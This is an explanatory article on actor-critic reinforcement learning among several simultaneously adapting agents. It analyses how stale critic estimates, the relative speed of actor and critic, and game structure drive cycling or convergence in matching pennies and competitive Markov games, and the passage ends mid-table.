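# Actor-critic learning among several adapting agents: instability and stale value estimates

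## How actor-critic learning works and what other learners change

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, here a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Actor-critic methods are a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that go back to work by Barto, Sutton and Anderson in 1983. An actor-critic agent has two parts that learn. The actor holds the policy, which sets the probability that the agent picks each action in a given situation. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from that situation. The actor then makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it was worse.

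Most of the theory concerns a single agent in an environment whose rules stay the same. When several agents learn at once, each critic estimates a quantity that the other agents keep changing, so its estimates may reflect policies the agents no longer use. This is one reason multi-agent training can be unstable. Another is that in some games learners would cycle even if every critic were perfect, so working out how much of the instability comes from stale estimates takes some care.

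### Policies, values and two updates

At each step the agent observes a state s, picks an action a with probability π(a | s), receives a reward r and arrives in a next state s′. The return is the sum of rewards from some step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value function is the average return from a state for an agent that keeps to its policy:

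V(s) = E[ G | start in s, follow π ]

The action value Q(s, a) is the same average when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Capital letters here stand for true values, and lowercase v and q stand for the critic's estimates.

The critic learns by the temporal-difference update. After each step it moves its estimate for s a little way towards the reward just received plus its own estimate for the next state:

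v(s) ← v(s) + α [ r + γ v(s′) − v(s) ]

The step size α sets how far the critic's estimate moves, and the quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, δ. Training one estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping. It lets the critic learn from a single step without waiting for the episode to end.

The actor learns by the policy-gradient update, where φ stands for the actor's parameters and β for its step size:

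φ ← φ + β δ ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient term is the direction of parameter change that makes action a more likely. The update moves the parameters in that direction when δ is positive and in the opposite direction when δ is negative.

A made-up example shows both updates. An agent stands at a fork. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 4.5. Going left gives a reward of 1 and leads to a market, where one more reward follows. The critic's estimates are 4 for the fork and 5 for the market, γ is 0.9, both step sizes are 0.1, and the actor chooses left or right with equal probability. The agent goes left. The temporal-difference error is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 1.5, so the critic's estimate for the fork rises from 4 to 4.15. The actor stores one preference number per action, both starting at zero, and converts them to probabilities with softmax. The preference for left rises by 0.1 × 1.5 ×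 0.5 = 0.075, the preference for right falls by the same amount, and the probability of going left rises from 50% to about 53.7%.

An agent can also learn without a critic by using the observed return in place of δ, as the REINFORCE algorithm does. Its updates are noisy because each one depends on chance events across a whole episode. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared REINFORCE with two standard actor-critic algorithms, A2C and PPO, on a small grid where one agent has to collect an item. REINFORCE solved the task in most runs by the end of 100,000 steps, but its returns varied widely throughout. A2C and PPO reached the best possible performance in every run within 60,000 steps. However, a critic introduces bias because its estimates may not match the true values, and this bias can grow when other agents are learning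 too.

### Which part should learn faster

The actor and the critic depend on each other. The critic estimates the value of a policy that the actor is changing, and the actor changes it using the critic's estimates. Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) analysed what has become the standard way out, which is to let the critic learn faster, and gave a full convergence proof in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2003). Both step sizes shrink over time, slowly enough that their sums are infinite and fast enough that the sums of their squares are finite. The further condition concerns the ratio of actor step β to critic step α at update k:

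Σₖ (βₖ / αₖ)ᵈ < ∞ for some d > 0

So the actor's step size has to become negligible relative to the critic's, which is called timescale separation. Actor steps of 1/k and critic steps of 1/k^0.6 satisfy all of these requirements, and by update 10,000 the critic's step is about 40 times the actor's.

If the actor's policy stayed fixed, the critic's parameters would converge to a point specific to that policy. When the policy changes slowly enough, that point drifts, but the distance between it and the critic's current parameters still goes to zero. The tracking error, which is the gap between the critic's estimates and the true values under the current policy, therefore vanishes as far as the form of the critic allows. Konda and Tsitsiklis also point to a practical benefit of slow policy changes, which is that data from recent episodes remain informative about the current policy.

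Konda and Tsitsiklis prove only that, for critics that are linear in a suitable set of features, the gradient of the agent's average cost repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero. A policy with zero gradient need not be the best one, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, still lists the lack of global guarantees outside small lookup-table problems among the field's practical weaknesses. The early results also applied only in the limit of infinite training. *A Finite Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor Critic Methods* (2020) was the first to bound how many samples are needed when the actor and critic update simultaneously. Earlier finite-time work had covered a "decoupled" version, which freezes the actor while the critic updates its estimates.

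A fast critic is not the only order that works, however. Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022), in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, swapped the two speeds and proved that the result, which they call critic-actor, also converges when the agent keeps a separate table entry for every state and action. Their explanation goes back to two classical methods for solving a decision problem whose rules are fully known. Policy iteration computes the value of the current policy, switches to the actions that look best under those values, and repeats. Value iteration never finishes evaluating any policy. It sets each state's value to whatever the best action would give under the current estimates, over and over:

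v(s) ← maxₐ E[ r + γ v(s′) | s, a ]

A fast critic with a slow actor imitates policy iteration, because the critic nearly finishes evaluating each policy before the actor changes it. A fast actor with a slow critic imitates value iteration. By the time the critic changes, the actor has put nearly all its probability on the action with the highest estimated value, so the critic's average over the actor's choices nearly equals a maximum. The proof requires the actor's preferences to stay within a fixed bound, so the final policy is within some small ε of optimal, and a looser bound makes ε smaller.

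In tests on grid worlds of up to 10,000 states, Bhatnagar and colleagues found no clear winner between actor-critic and critic-actor. In the largest lookup-table setting, after 100 million steps, the distance from the optimal values was about 370 for actor-critic and 156 for critic-actor, yet the average rewards were 88.7 and 88.8. Quite inaccurate values can apparently support a good policy, as long as they rank the actions correctly. Guin and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, later proved convergence for both orders in tasks that end at a goal state, using update rules that differ only in their step sizes. *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (2024) extended the reversed order to critics that approximate values instead of tabulating them, and derived a better sample complexity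 for it than for actor-critic.

A critic that lags behind its own actor does not by itself prevent learning. In critic-actor, the estimates can differ from the value of the current policy for most of training. The scheme still converges because value iteration has a single fixed point, the optimal value function, and each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. The optimal value function stays fixed because nothing else in the environment is learning.

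### Other agents inside the value function

The usual model for several agents is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a discount factor. In every state all agents act at once. Their joint action determines each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Write πᵢ for agent i's policy and π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone else. Agent i's value is then a function of all of them:

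Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | s) π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) [ rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ]

The outer sum runs over joint actions a = (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), the inner sum over next states, and T gives the probability of each next state. The other agents' policies appear both as weights on the current joint actions and in the continuation value, which is the reward expected from the next state onward.

Now a second agent joins the market from the example. The first agent receives 6 if the second shares and 1 if it keeps. When the second agent shares 80% of the time, the market is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5 to the first agent. If the second agent then learns that keeping suits it better and shares only 40% of the time, the market is worth only 3. For a first agent that goes left half the time, the value of the fork drops from 5 to 4.1, even though neither the first agent's policy nor the rules of the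 game have changed.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, state the point in general form. If the others update from π₋ᵢ to π′₋ᵢ, then in general

Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≠ Jᵢ(πᵢ, π′₋ᵢ)

where J is the expected return from the start of play. Equality remains possible, for instance when the change happens in a state that the first agent never visits.

This is called non-stationarity in the literature, and definitions differ on what changes. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, define it as change in the agents' joint behaviour, which also changes the best response that each agent is trying to learn. They add that if the other agents stop learning, even with random policies, the problem becomes an ordinary single-agent one. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing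 with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as change in the transitions and rewards that each agent perceives. Albrecht and colleagues make a distinction that matters more for critics. A lone learner already faces a moving target, because its own policy changes and because bootstrapped targets contain estimates that change. With several learners, the environment also appears to change, but only because the other agents' policies do.

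From here on, non-stationarity means the change in one agent's rewards and transitions that comes from the other agents' learning. None of these definitions depends on whether the critic has kept up, so the tracking error can be small even in a non-stationary environment if the critic learns quickly and the other agents learn slowly.

The single-agent step-size rule only partly carries over to several agents. In Konda and Tsitsiklis's proof, the critic's resting point depends on one set of actor parameters, and small actor steps keep it nearly still. In a Markov game, the resting point depends on every agent's parameters, so an agent's critic can fall behind even if its own actor takes tiny steps, because other agents take large ones. Slowing all the actors relative to all the critics should let the critics keep up. Even then, accurate critics don't guarantee convergence, because actors with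 different rewards are in general not improving any common quantity, whereas a single actor improves one fixed objective. Reversing the order, so that actors learn faster than critics, has a similar problem because the optimal value function each critic approaches now shifts with the other agents' play.

### Baselines, targets and action values

Whether a stale estimate does harm depends on where it enters the actor's update. The general form of that update, averaged over the agent's own actions in a state, is

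E[ (X − b(s)) ∇ log π(a | s) ]

where X stands in for the return and b(s) is a baseline, a value subtracted to reduce noise that does not depend on the action taken. An estimate can serve as the baseline, as part of X through bootstrapping, or as the whole of X when the critic estimates action values directly.

A stale baseline adds noise but no bias. Its average contribution is

E[ b(s) ∇ log π(a | s) ] = b(s) Σₐ π(a | s) ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)
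= b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero, however wrong b(s) is. Albrecht and colleagues give the same derivation averaged over states.

For a bootstrapped target, suppose the critic's estimate for the next state is off by an error e, so that v(s′) = V(s′) + e(s′). The target r + γ v(s′) then adds this to the actor's average update:

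γ E[ e(s′) ∇ log π(a | s) ] = γ Σₐ ∇π(a | s) ē(s, a)

Here ē(s, a) is the average error over the states to which action a leads. If it is the same for every action it factors out and the sum is zero, as before. If the error is larger behind one action than behind another, the update is biased. The case of a stale action value is even shorter. With q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + e(s, a), the extra term is

E[ e(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ] = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) e(s, a)

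and again only an error common to all actions cancels.

In the fork example, a stale baseline leaves the average update correct, but a stale value in the target can reverse its direction. Suppose the critic had settled at 5 for both the fork and the market when the second agent cut its sharing to 40%. Going left is now worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, less than the 4.5 for going right. At even odds, the correct average update to the preference for left, before multiplying by the step size, is 0.5 × 0.5 × (3.7 − 4.5) = −0.2. An agent that uses fresh returns with the stale baseline of 5 gets an average update of −0.65 when it goes left and +0.25 when it goes right, which still averages to −0.2. An up-to-date baseline of 4.1 would have given −0.2 in both cases. An agent that uses the stale market value in its target rates going left at 5.5 and gets an average update of +0.25. It moves steadily towards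 the worse action, and collecting more data at the fork does not help until the market estimate comes down.

A2C uses the critic's estimates both as a baseline and as part of the target. In the temporal-difference error r + γ v(s′) − v(s), the baseline is v(s), and a stale estimate there adds only noise. The target includes v(s′), where a stale estimate can bias the update. Adding up several observed rewards before bootstrapping partly reduces this problem. Albrecht and colleagues measured the effect in their single-agent grid over 10,000 episodes. Bias fell and variance rose as the number of observed steps grew from one to ten, and complete returns had the most variance and no bias. When γ is close to 1, however, discounting over five or ten steps shrinks a stale estimate very little, so in long games the target still depends heavily on it.

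### Lagging values, old data and cycling games

Three faults can make a learning curve fluctuate in the same way. The one just described is lag, where the critic is moving towards the right values but has not reached them. Updating the critic more times for each actor update, or slowing every agent's actor updates, should reduce it.

Stored data poses a separate problem, because a critic can fit data from old opponents perfectly and still be wrong. Many algorithms keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. For a lone agent, the policy-gradient theorem rules out using old data directly in the actor's update, but a value learner such as Q-learning can in principle use it safely, since an old transition is still a true sample of how the environment behaves. In a Markov game, an old transition shows how the environment behaved under the other agents' old policies.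 If half the buffer dates from when the second agent shared 80% of the time and half from after the change, a fully trained critic values the market at 4. Going left then appears to be worth 4.6, just above the 4.5 for going right, and further training on the same buffer does not correct the mistake. Papoudakis and colleagues describe one correction, by Foerster and co-workers in 2017, which reweights old experience to match current play and markedly improved independent Q-learners on a task in the video game StarCraft. Another response is to use critics that take every agent's actions as input.

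In some games, learners can cycle even when all values are exact. Papoudakis and colleagues illustrate this with repeated rock-paper-scissors. If one player favours paper, the other learns to favour scissors, the first responds with rock, and so on. The game has a single state, so there is no continuation value to go stale, and the players can keep cycling even if each knows the exact expected reward of every action. The same can happen in matching pennies, where each player has two actions. Albrecht and colleagues cite a convergence result for agents that follow the gradient of their own expected reward in infinitely small steps. The agents' average reward converges to that of a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. The result covers only games with two agents and two actions, and it does not guarantee that the policies themselves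 settle.

The cleanest way to separate these faults is to replace the critic with exact values for the current policies. This removes both the lag and the influence of old data, so any cycling that remains comes from the game and the actors' update rule. Researchers can do this in games small enough to solve by computer. In larger games they have to rely on indirect comparisons, such as speeding up the critic or discarding old experience. The results are harder to interpret because each change also tends to alter the noise in the actor's updates.

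## Matching pennies: what a delayed value estimate does

Matching pennies is small enough to compare exact and lagging values by hand. Two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. At the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time, because if either favored one side, the other could exploit it. The game has only one state, so there is no continuation value, but a critic's action values can still be out of date because the value of showing heads depends on how often the opponent currently shows heads.

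### Gradient learners with exact values

Let x be the first player's probability of heads minus ½, and let y be the same for the second player. The first player's expected payoff is 4xy. Heads is worth 2y to that player and tails −2y, a difference of 4y. For the second player the difference is −4x. If both players follow the gradient of their own expected payoff in very small steps, with step size η, then

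x′ = 4ηy, y′ = −4ηx

where the prime means change per step. The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(4ηy) + 2y(−4ηx) = 0, so the players circle the equilibrium for ever. With η = 0.001, one revolution takes π/(2η), or about 1,571 steps. Nothing here is stale. The first player moves towards heads for as long as the second leans towards heads, and by the time that lean has gone, the first player has a lean of its own for the second to exploit.

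In *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (2000), Singh, Kearns and Mansour worked out this behaviour for every game with two players and two actions. They called the small-step limit infinitesimal gradient ascent. Each player's gradient depends on the other's policy through one number, which in matching pennies is 4 for the first player and −4 for the second. If the product of the two numbers is zero or positive, play settles at a Nash equilibrium. If it is negative, the gradients move play along ellipses, and it cycles forever when their centre lies inside the range of legal probabilities. A path that reaches the edge of that range slides along it until it joins an orbit that fits inside. Average payoffs reach the equilibrium level in every case. The analysis assumes that each player knows the payoffs and sees the opponent's current probabilities, which amounts to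 having a perfect critic.

Fixed-size steps also add a little instability. When both players step simultaneously, each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + 16η²), so the distance grows by about 1.3% per revolution at η = 0.001. Singh and colleagues extend their result to step sizes that shrink over time, such as k^(−2/3) at step k. This is consistent with the formula, because the total growth depends on the sum of the squared step sizes, which is finite for this schedule.

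### Gradient learners with lagging critics

Now give each player a critic. The first player's estimate m tracks 4y, the second player's estimate n tracks −4x, and the actors use the estimates in place of the true differences:

m′ = α(4y − m), n′ = α(−4x − n)
x′ = ηm, y′ = ηn

As before, α is the critic's step size. An estimate of this kind reflects play that is on average about 1/α steps old. The equations leave out sampling noise, so lag alone causes any departure from the circle.

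Writing z = x + iy turns the four equations into two, and looking for solutions proportional to e^(λt) gives

λ² + αλ + 4iηα = 0

The real part of λ is the rate at which the distance from equilibrium grows, and the imaginary part is the speed of rotation. One root dies away quickly. When η is small compared with α, the other is approximately

λ ≈ −4iη + 16η²/α

The real part is positive for every positive η and α, so play spirals outward. A faster critic only slows the spiral.

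With η = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium grows by about 28% per revolution. With α = 0.01, it grows about 6.7-fold. These figures come from the exact roots, because the approximation is poor at α = 0.01, where it would give 12-fold. If play starts at a distance of 0.05, for instance with one player choosing heads 55% of the time, it reaches the edge of the legal range after about nine revolutions with the faster critic and little more than one with the slower critic.

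In matching pennies, the circling comes from the game itself and the gradient update, since it persists with exact values. The outward drift comes almost entirely from the critics' lag, which at α = 0.1 contributes about 20 times as much as the discrete steps do. The first player's estimate keeps favouring heads for a while after the second player has begun to lean towards tails, so each swing overshoots.

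A separate analysis of delay gives the same split. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025), in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, studied matching pennies with rewards that arrive d steps late, and learners that give the latest reward an extra weight w as a forecast of the next one. They found that the distance from equilibrium grows exponentially at a rate proportional to

d − w + ½

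The delay moves play away from the equilibrium, the forecast moves it back, and the ½ comes from discrete steps. Setting w to zero and d to 1/α, and scaling by 16η², gives 16η²/α + 8η², the sum of the two effects calculated above. Learners that use w = 1, the usual "optimistic" choice, converge without delay but diverge with a single step of delay. In an experiment with a delay of ten steps, the players' combined regret (how much they lose compared with the best fixed strategies in hindsight) fell to a small value with weights of 11, 13 and 15, but stayed large and oscillated with weights from 1 to 9.

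Forecasting doesn't remove the slowdown caused by delay. In *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction*, Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2026) proved convergence rates for a wider class of zero-sum games without limits on the strategies. If the learners correct for the delay and forecast one step beyond it, the guaranteed time to get within a given distance of equilibrium grows as the fifth power of the delay. If they instead forecast about half the delay beyond it, they can take larger steps, and the guaranteed time grows only slightly faster than the square of the delay.

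A critic's lag looks even easier to correct. Rearranging the first critic equation gives

4y = m + m′/α

so an actor could recover the exact value by adding the critic's latest change, divided by α. The trouble is that a real critic learns from sampled wins and losses, and for such a critic this sum is simply the latest reward. The correction removes the lag by throwing away all the averaging that the critic was there to do. The players in both of these analyses observe the expected reward of every action without noise, so the results don't show how much of the benefit would survive sampling.

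The other obvious remedy is timescale separation, using the single-agent schedule with actor steps of 1/k and critic steps of 1/k^0.6. The growth per step is then about 16/k^1.4, which has a finite sum, and the total growth after step one million is only about 17%. The critics do catch up, but even with good critics the strategies only circle the equilibrium without converging to it.

### Actors that respond at once

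A gradient actor adds each new estimate to everything it has accumulated so far. Suppose instead that the actor keeps no record of its own and sets its policy directly from the critic's current estimate:

x = km, y = kn

The constant k measures how strongly the players respond. Substituting into the critic equations gives

m′ = α(4kn − m), n′ = α(−4km − n)
λ = α(−1 ± 4ik)

The real part is now −α, so play spirals inward even though the critics lag exactly as before. The critics hold the only memory left in the system, and it fades at rate α. The lag damps the motion because it stops each player from chasing the other's latest move.

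Softmax is a policy of this kind, choosing heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m/τ)), where the temperature τ sets how much the player randomises. Near even odds, this gives k = 1/(4τ). In the small-step limit, each revolution multiplies the distance from equilibrium by e^(−2πτ), which is a 47% reduction for τ = 0.1, and the critic's speed affects only how long a revolution takes. With finite steps, the critic must also be slow, because play near the equilibrium converges only if α is below 2/(1 + 1/τ²), or about 0.02 for τ = 0.1.

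The table gives the change in distance per revolution near the equilibrium. The gradient column shows the effect of lag alone, and the softmax column also includes the effect of whole steps.

| Critic's step size α | Gradient actor, η = 0.001 | Softmax actor, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | grows by 28% | moves away from equilibrium |
| 0.01 | multiplied by 6.7 | shrinks by 27% |
| 0.001 | multiplied by 81 | shrinks by 45% |

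So slowing the critic makes one kind of actor worse and the other better. Whether a stale estimate does harm depends on how the actor uses it.

Many actors fall between these extremes and move gradually towards the softmax response, at some rate ρ:

x′ = ρ(km − x), y′ = ρ(kn − y)

In the small-step limit, play near the equilibrium converges if and only if

1/τ < √(α/ρ) + √(ρ/α)

The right-hand side is smallest when the actor and critic learn at the same speed, and convergence then requires a temperature above 0.5. At τ = 0.1, convergence requires one of them to learn about 98 times as fast as the other, but either can be the faster one. This resembles the single-agent result that both actor-critic and critic-actor can converge, though here the speeds must differ because two lags of similar length add up to a late response.

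### Smoothed fictitious play and individual Q-learning

The actor that responds at once corresponds to two known learning rules. In fictitious play, each player records how often the opponent has chosen each action and plays the best reply to those frequencies. The smoothed version replaces the best reply with a softmax-like response. In matching pennies, the first player's record of y, multiplied by 4, equals the estimate m. Because the record averages over the whole history, its step size falls as 1/t and it reflects increasingly old play. Smoothed fictitious play nevertheless converges in two-player zero-sum games and in games where all players receive the same reward.

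Individual Q-learning reaches a similar result without observing the opponent. In *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, Leslie and Collins (2005) had each player estimate the value of its own actions from its own rewards and choose among them by a smooth response. Rarely chosen actions would ordinarily get few updates, so their estimates would go stale faster. The algorithm compensates by dividing the step size by the probability of the action taken, so that on average every estimate moves at the same rate. In *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain this correction and build on it for games with several states, where they update continuation values even more slowly.

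Leslie and Collins prove that play converges with probability 1 in two-player zero-sum games and in two-player games with a shared reward. The limit is a Nash distribution, in which each player's policy is the smooth response to the other's. They need this in place of a Nash equilibrium because the actions mixed at an equilibrium all have the same value, so a player can't work out from the values alone how often to play each one. In matching pennies the Nash distribution is the same as the Nash equilibrium, since equal values give even odds. In less symmetrical games the temperature shifts the result away from the Nash equilibrium. *Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games* (2024) extends the convergence result to games with many players, where each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from two-player games, provided the whole game is zero-sum or the players' incentives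 follow one common function.

The same two researchers, Leslie and Collins, had earlier taken the opposite approach, with fast critics, in *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games* (2002). They start from Littman and Stone's complaint that value estimates cannot change fast enough to keep up with changing opponents. Their actor moves slowly towards the smooth response while the critic learns on a faster timescale. They prove that the critics' errors vanish and that play then follows the same path as smoothed fictitious play, with the same guarantees.

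They also found that play can cycle even when the value estimates are accurate. In a three-player version of matching pennies, the first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. At some temperatures, play is drawn into a cycle although the critics' errors go to zero. Leslie and Collins solved this game by having each player adjust its policy at a different speed. Their proof's only condition on the critics is that no player be "reckless", meaning that each must learn its values faster than it adjusts its policy. Individual Q-learning violates this condition because its policy follows the estimates immediately, but it still converges in two-player zero-sum games. The condition is therefore sufficient for their method of proof but not necessary for convergence in two-player matching pennies.

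### Win or learn fast

Another line of work kept the gradient actor and changed its step size. Bowling and Veloso (2001) proposed WoLF ("win or learn fast") in *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*. A player takes small steps while winning and large steps while losing. The idea is that a player doing unusually well should expect the others to change.

Bowling (2003), in *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations*, gives the exact rule and its proof. A player is winning if its current policy earns more against the opponent's current policy than its equilibrium policy would. In matching pennies the equilibrium policy always earns zero, so the first player is winning when 4xy is positive. That is also exactly when x is moving away from zero. The rule therefore slows every movement away from the equilibrium and speeds up every movement towards it, which turns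 the circle into an inward spiral. Each revolution multiplies the distance by

(ℓmin / ℓmax)²

where ℓmin and ℓmax scale the step sizes for winning and losing. A ratio of 2 between them leaves a quarter of the distance after each revolution. The spiral still converges if only one of the two players uses the rule, though more slowly.

Outside zero-sum games, a player can earn less than its equilibrium payoff solely because of how the opponent plays, even when its current policy does better against that opponent than its equilibrium policy would. If the rule counted this as losing, the player would take large steps away from the equilibrium. Bowling gives a two-action example where this happens.

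The proof covers two-player, two-action games with infinitely small steps, where the players know both an equilibrium and the opponent's current probabilities. To make the rule practical, Bowling combined it with a Q-learning critic and replaced the unknown equilibrium with the player's average past policy. Over a million rounds of matching pennies, this learner's policy oscillated around even odds with shrinking swings, while the same algorithm with an ordinary step size showed no sign of converging. Bowling also ran a larger test on grid soccer, a small two-player game with many states, freezing each policy after a million steps of self-play and training a new opponent to beat it. The WoLF policies did better against these opponents than policies trained with either the small or the large step size throughout, so the benefit came from changing the step size at the right moments rather than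 from a better fixed step size.

The three-player game was harder for this method too. It failed to converge with a ratio of 2 but converged with a ratio of 3. Bowling attributes this to the extra time a change takes to pass through the additional player before it returns to the first. This delay is part of the game itself, so even a perfect critic would not remove it. He left open which games need larger ratios and why.

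We can infer little from these results about how WoLF copes with a slow critic. At α = 0.1, the 28% growth from lag is small compared with the fourfold reduction per revolution, but growth from lag rises as the critic slows, and a stale critic would also misjudge when the player is winning. Bowling warns against policy steps too large for the value updates to follow. He also warns that in longer games, where values pass back from state to state, credit for the right choice can be lost if a reward takes too long to reach the state where the decisive choice was made, because that state's value may already have cycled into a low period.

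### Average play and current play

Players who circle for ever still show heads half the time on average. The equation y′ = −4ηx gives a short proof. Adding up both sides over T steps gives

average of x = (y(0) − y(T)) / (4ηT)

Since y stays between −½ and ½, the average of x can't exceed 1/(4ηT) in absolute value. With η = 0.001, the first player's average probability of heads is within a quarter of a percentage point of 50% after 100,000 steps. The same argument works for y. The averages approach equilibrium because errors on opposite sides of the circle cancel, even though the current policies get no closer to it.

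The difference matters as soon as someone uses the result. If training stops when the first player shows heads 75% of the time, an opponent who notices can always show tails and win 0.5 per round on average. Bowling objects to Singh and colleagues' guarantee on the same grounds, because a good average payoff allows long stretches of very poor play if equally good stretches balance them. The difference is not limited to gradient learners. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) notes that multiplicative weights, a standard method in online learning, also converges on average in zero-sum matrix games, often with no guarantee for the current policy.

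One could deploy the average policy. In *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*, Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018) plotted the dynamics of several actor-critic updates in matching pennies and similar games, and the average policy converged in every game they tried. But they note that computing the average is complicated in larger games and may require storing a lot of past data when a neural network represents the policy. Averaging the network's parameters instead doesn't work, because the resulting network generally doesn't play the average policy.

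Smoothed fictitious play avoids the problem by averaging inside the estimate. Each player responds to the opponent's average play, and the response changes smoothly with that average, so when the averages settle, the current policies settle too. The original fictitious play uses an exact best reply, so a tiny change in the average near even odds can flip the reply from always heads to always tails, and current play can keep jumping while the averages converge. A gradient actor can get similar damping from a penalty for moving away from even odds, which is one form of the regularised policy gradients that researchers later applied to poker.

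Averages are also less dependable when the payoffs change. *Synchronization in Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games Triggers Divergence from Nash Equilibrium* (2024) examines a version of matching pennies whose equilibrium moves back and forth by a fortieth. When this movement had the same frequency as the players' cycling, each oscillation pushed play a little further from equilibrium, and even the average missed it. In a game with several states, continuation values could plausibly have a similar effect, since they change the payoffs in one state at the pace of learning in the others. Learning can become more erratic in such games. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) reports chaotic learning in a two-state matching pennies game where the players swap roles between states. The chaos occurred at a discount factor of 0.95, and exploration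 suppressed it.

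## Competitive Markov games: why slow value estimates can help

In a game with several states, a choice matters partly for where it leads, and the worth of a later state depends on how both players are learning to play there. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent*, treat each state of a two-player zero-sum Markov game as a matrix game of its own. If the first player chooses a and the second chooses b in state s, the first player's payoff is

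Q(s; a, b) = r(s, a, b) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′)

and the second player's is the negative of that. The rules fix the reward r, but the continuation value V(s′) moves whenever either player changes its policy in a later state. If policies at later states change quickly, so do the payoffs at earlier ones, and the players there adapt to a game that has already changed again. When play can return to the same states, the disturbance also comes back to where it started. Games whose states come in a fixed order are easier, because the last state is an ordinary matrix game that can settle first, followed by the one before it.

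Wei and colleagues' remedy is to make the continuation values slow on purpose. Although a slow critic drove gradient players away from equilibrium in matching pennies, slowness works here because the continuation values are the only slow part of the estimate.

### When an outdated value is the better guide

A made-up example shows how a slow critic can help. In state A, the first player can take a sure payoff of 0.05 or move to state B, where the two players play one round of matching pennies. B is worth zero at equilibrium, so the sure payoff is the right choice. Suppose play in B circles the equilibrium at a distance of 0.3, as it does with gradient learners. The value of B under current play is 4xy, where x and y are the players' deviations from playing heads with probability 1/2, and it swings between −0.18 and 0.18 twice per revolution. With γ = 0.9, a critic that tracks current play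 perfectly rates B above the sure payoff about 40% of the time, so the actor in A keeps changing direction. A critic that averages over many revolutions rates B at about zero throughout, so it ranks the two options correctly even though its tracking error is large at almost every moment.

The average lands on the right number because B has an equilibrium value that doesn't depend on how anyone currently plays. In 1953 Shapley, who introduced Markov games, extended value iteration to the zero-sum case. In place of the best action's value, each state gets the minimax value of its matrix game, which is the most the first player can guarantee against any opponent:

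v(s) ← max over x, min over y of E[ r + γ v(s′) | s, x, y ]

Here x and y are the two players' action probabilities in s. As with a single agent, each sweep shrinks the errors in the values by a factor of γ, so the values converge to a single fixed point. These minimax values depend only on the game, whereas the best values a lone learner could reach shift with the other agents' play. This removes one obstacle to running critics more slowly than actors. A slow critic can approach the minimax values if, between its updates, the actors nearly solve the matrix game at each state.

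### Optimistic gradients and a slow critic

The actors in Wei and colleagues' algorithm use optimistic gradient steps, the same kind of one-step forecast that makes matching pennies converge when there is no delay. Each iteration t has four stages, carried out at every state:

1. Form the payoff matrix Qₜ from the immediate rewards and the critic's old values Vₜ₋₁.
2. Estimate gₜ, the expected payoff of each of the first player's actions against the second player's current policy yₜ.
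3. Update the first player's policy twice with the same estimate:
 x̂ₜ₊₁ = Π[ x̂ₜ + η gₜ ]
 xₜ₊₁ = Π[ x̂ₜ₊₁ + η gₜ ]
4. Update the critic:
 Vₜ = (1 − αₜ) Vₜ₋₁ + αₜ ρₜ

Π replaces its argument with the nearest valid set of probabilities. The first line of stage 3 is an ordinary gradient step, and the second uses the latest gradient as a forecast of the next one. The first player acts according to x, and its next gradient step starts from x̂. The second player does the same with the signs reversed. In stage 4, ρₜ is the expected payoff in the state under both players' current policies, calculated using Qₜ.

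Neither player needs to see the other's actions. Both hold their policies fixed for a batch of steps, with a little added randomness so that every action occurs. Each then averages r + γ Vₜ₋₁(s′) over the times it took a given action in a given state. This average reflects the opponent's current behaviour, which affects the rewards and transitions.

The critic's weight is

αₜ = (H + 1) / (H + t), H = 2 / (1 − γ)

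For γ = 0.9, H is 20 and the weight is 21/(20 + t). The recursion implies that the payoffs in V are on average (t − 1)/22 iterations old, so the critic's memory covers roughly the last 5% of training, however long training lasts.

| Iteration t | Weight on the newest payoff | Average age of the payoffs in V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
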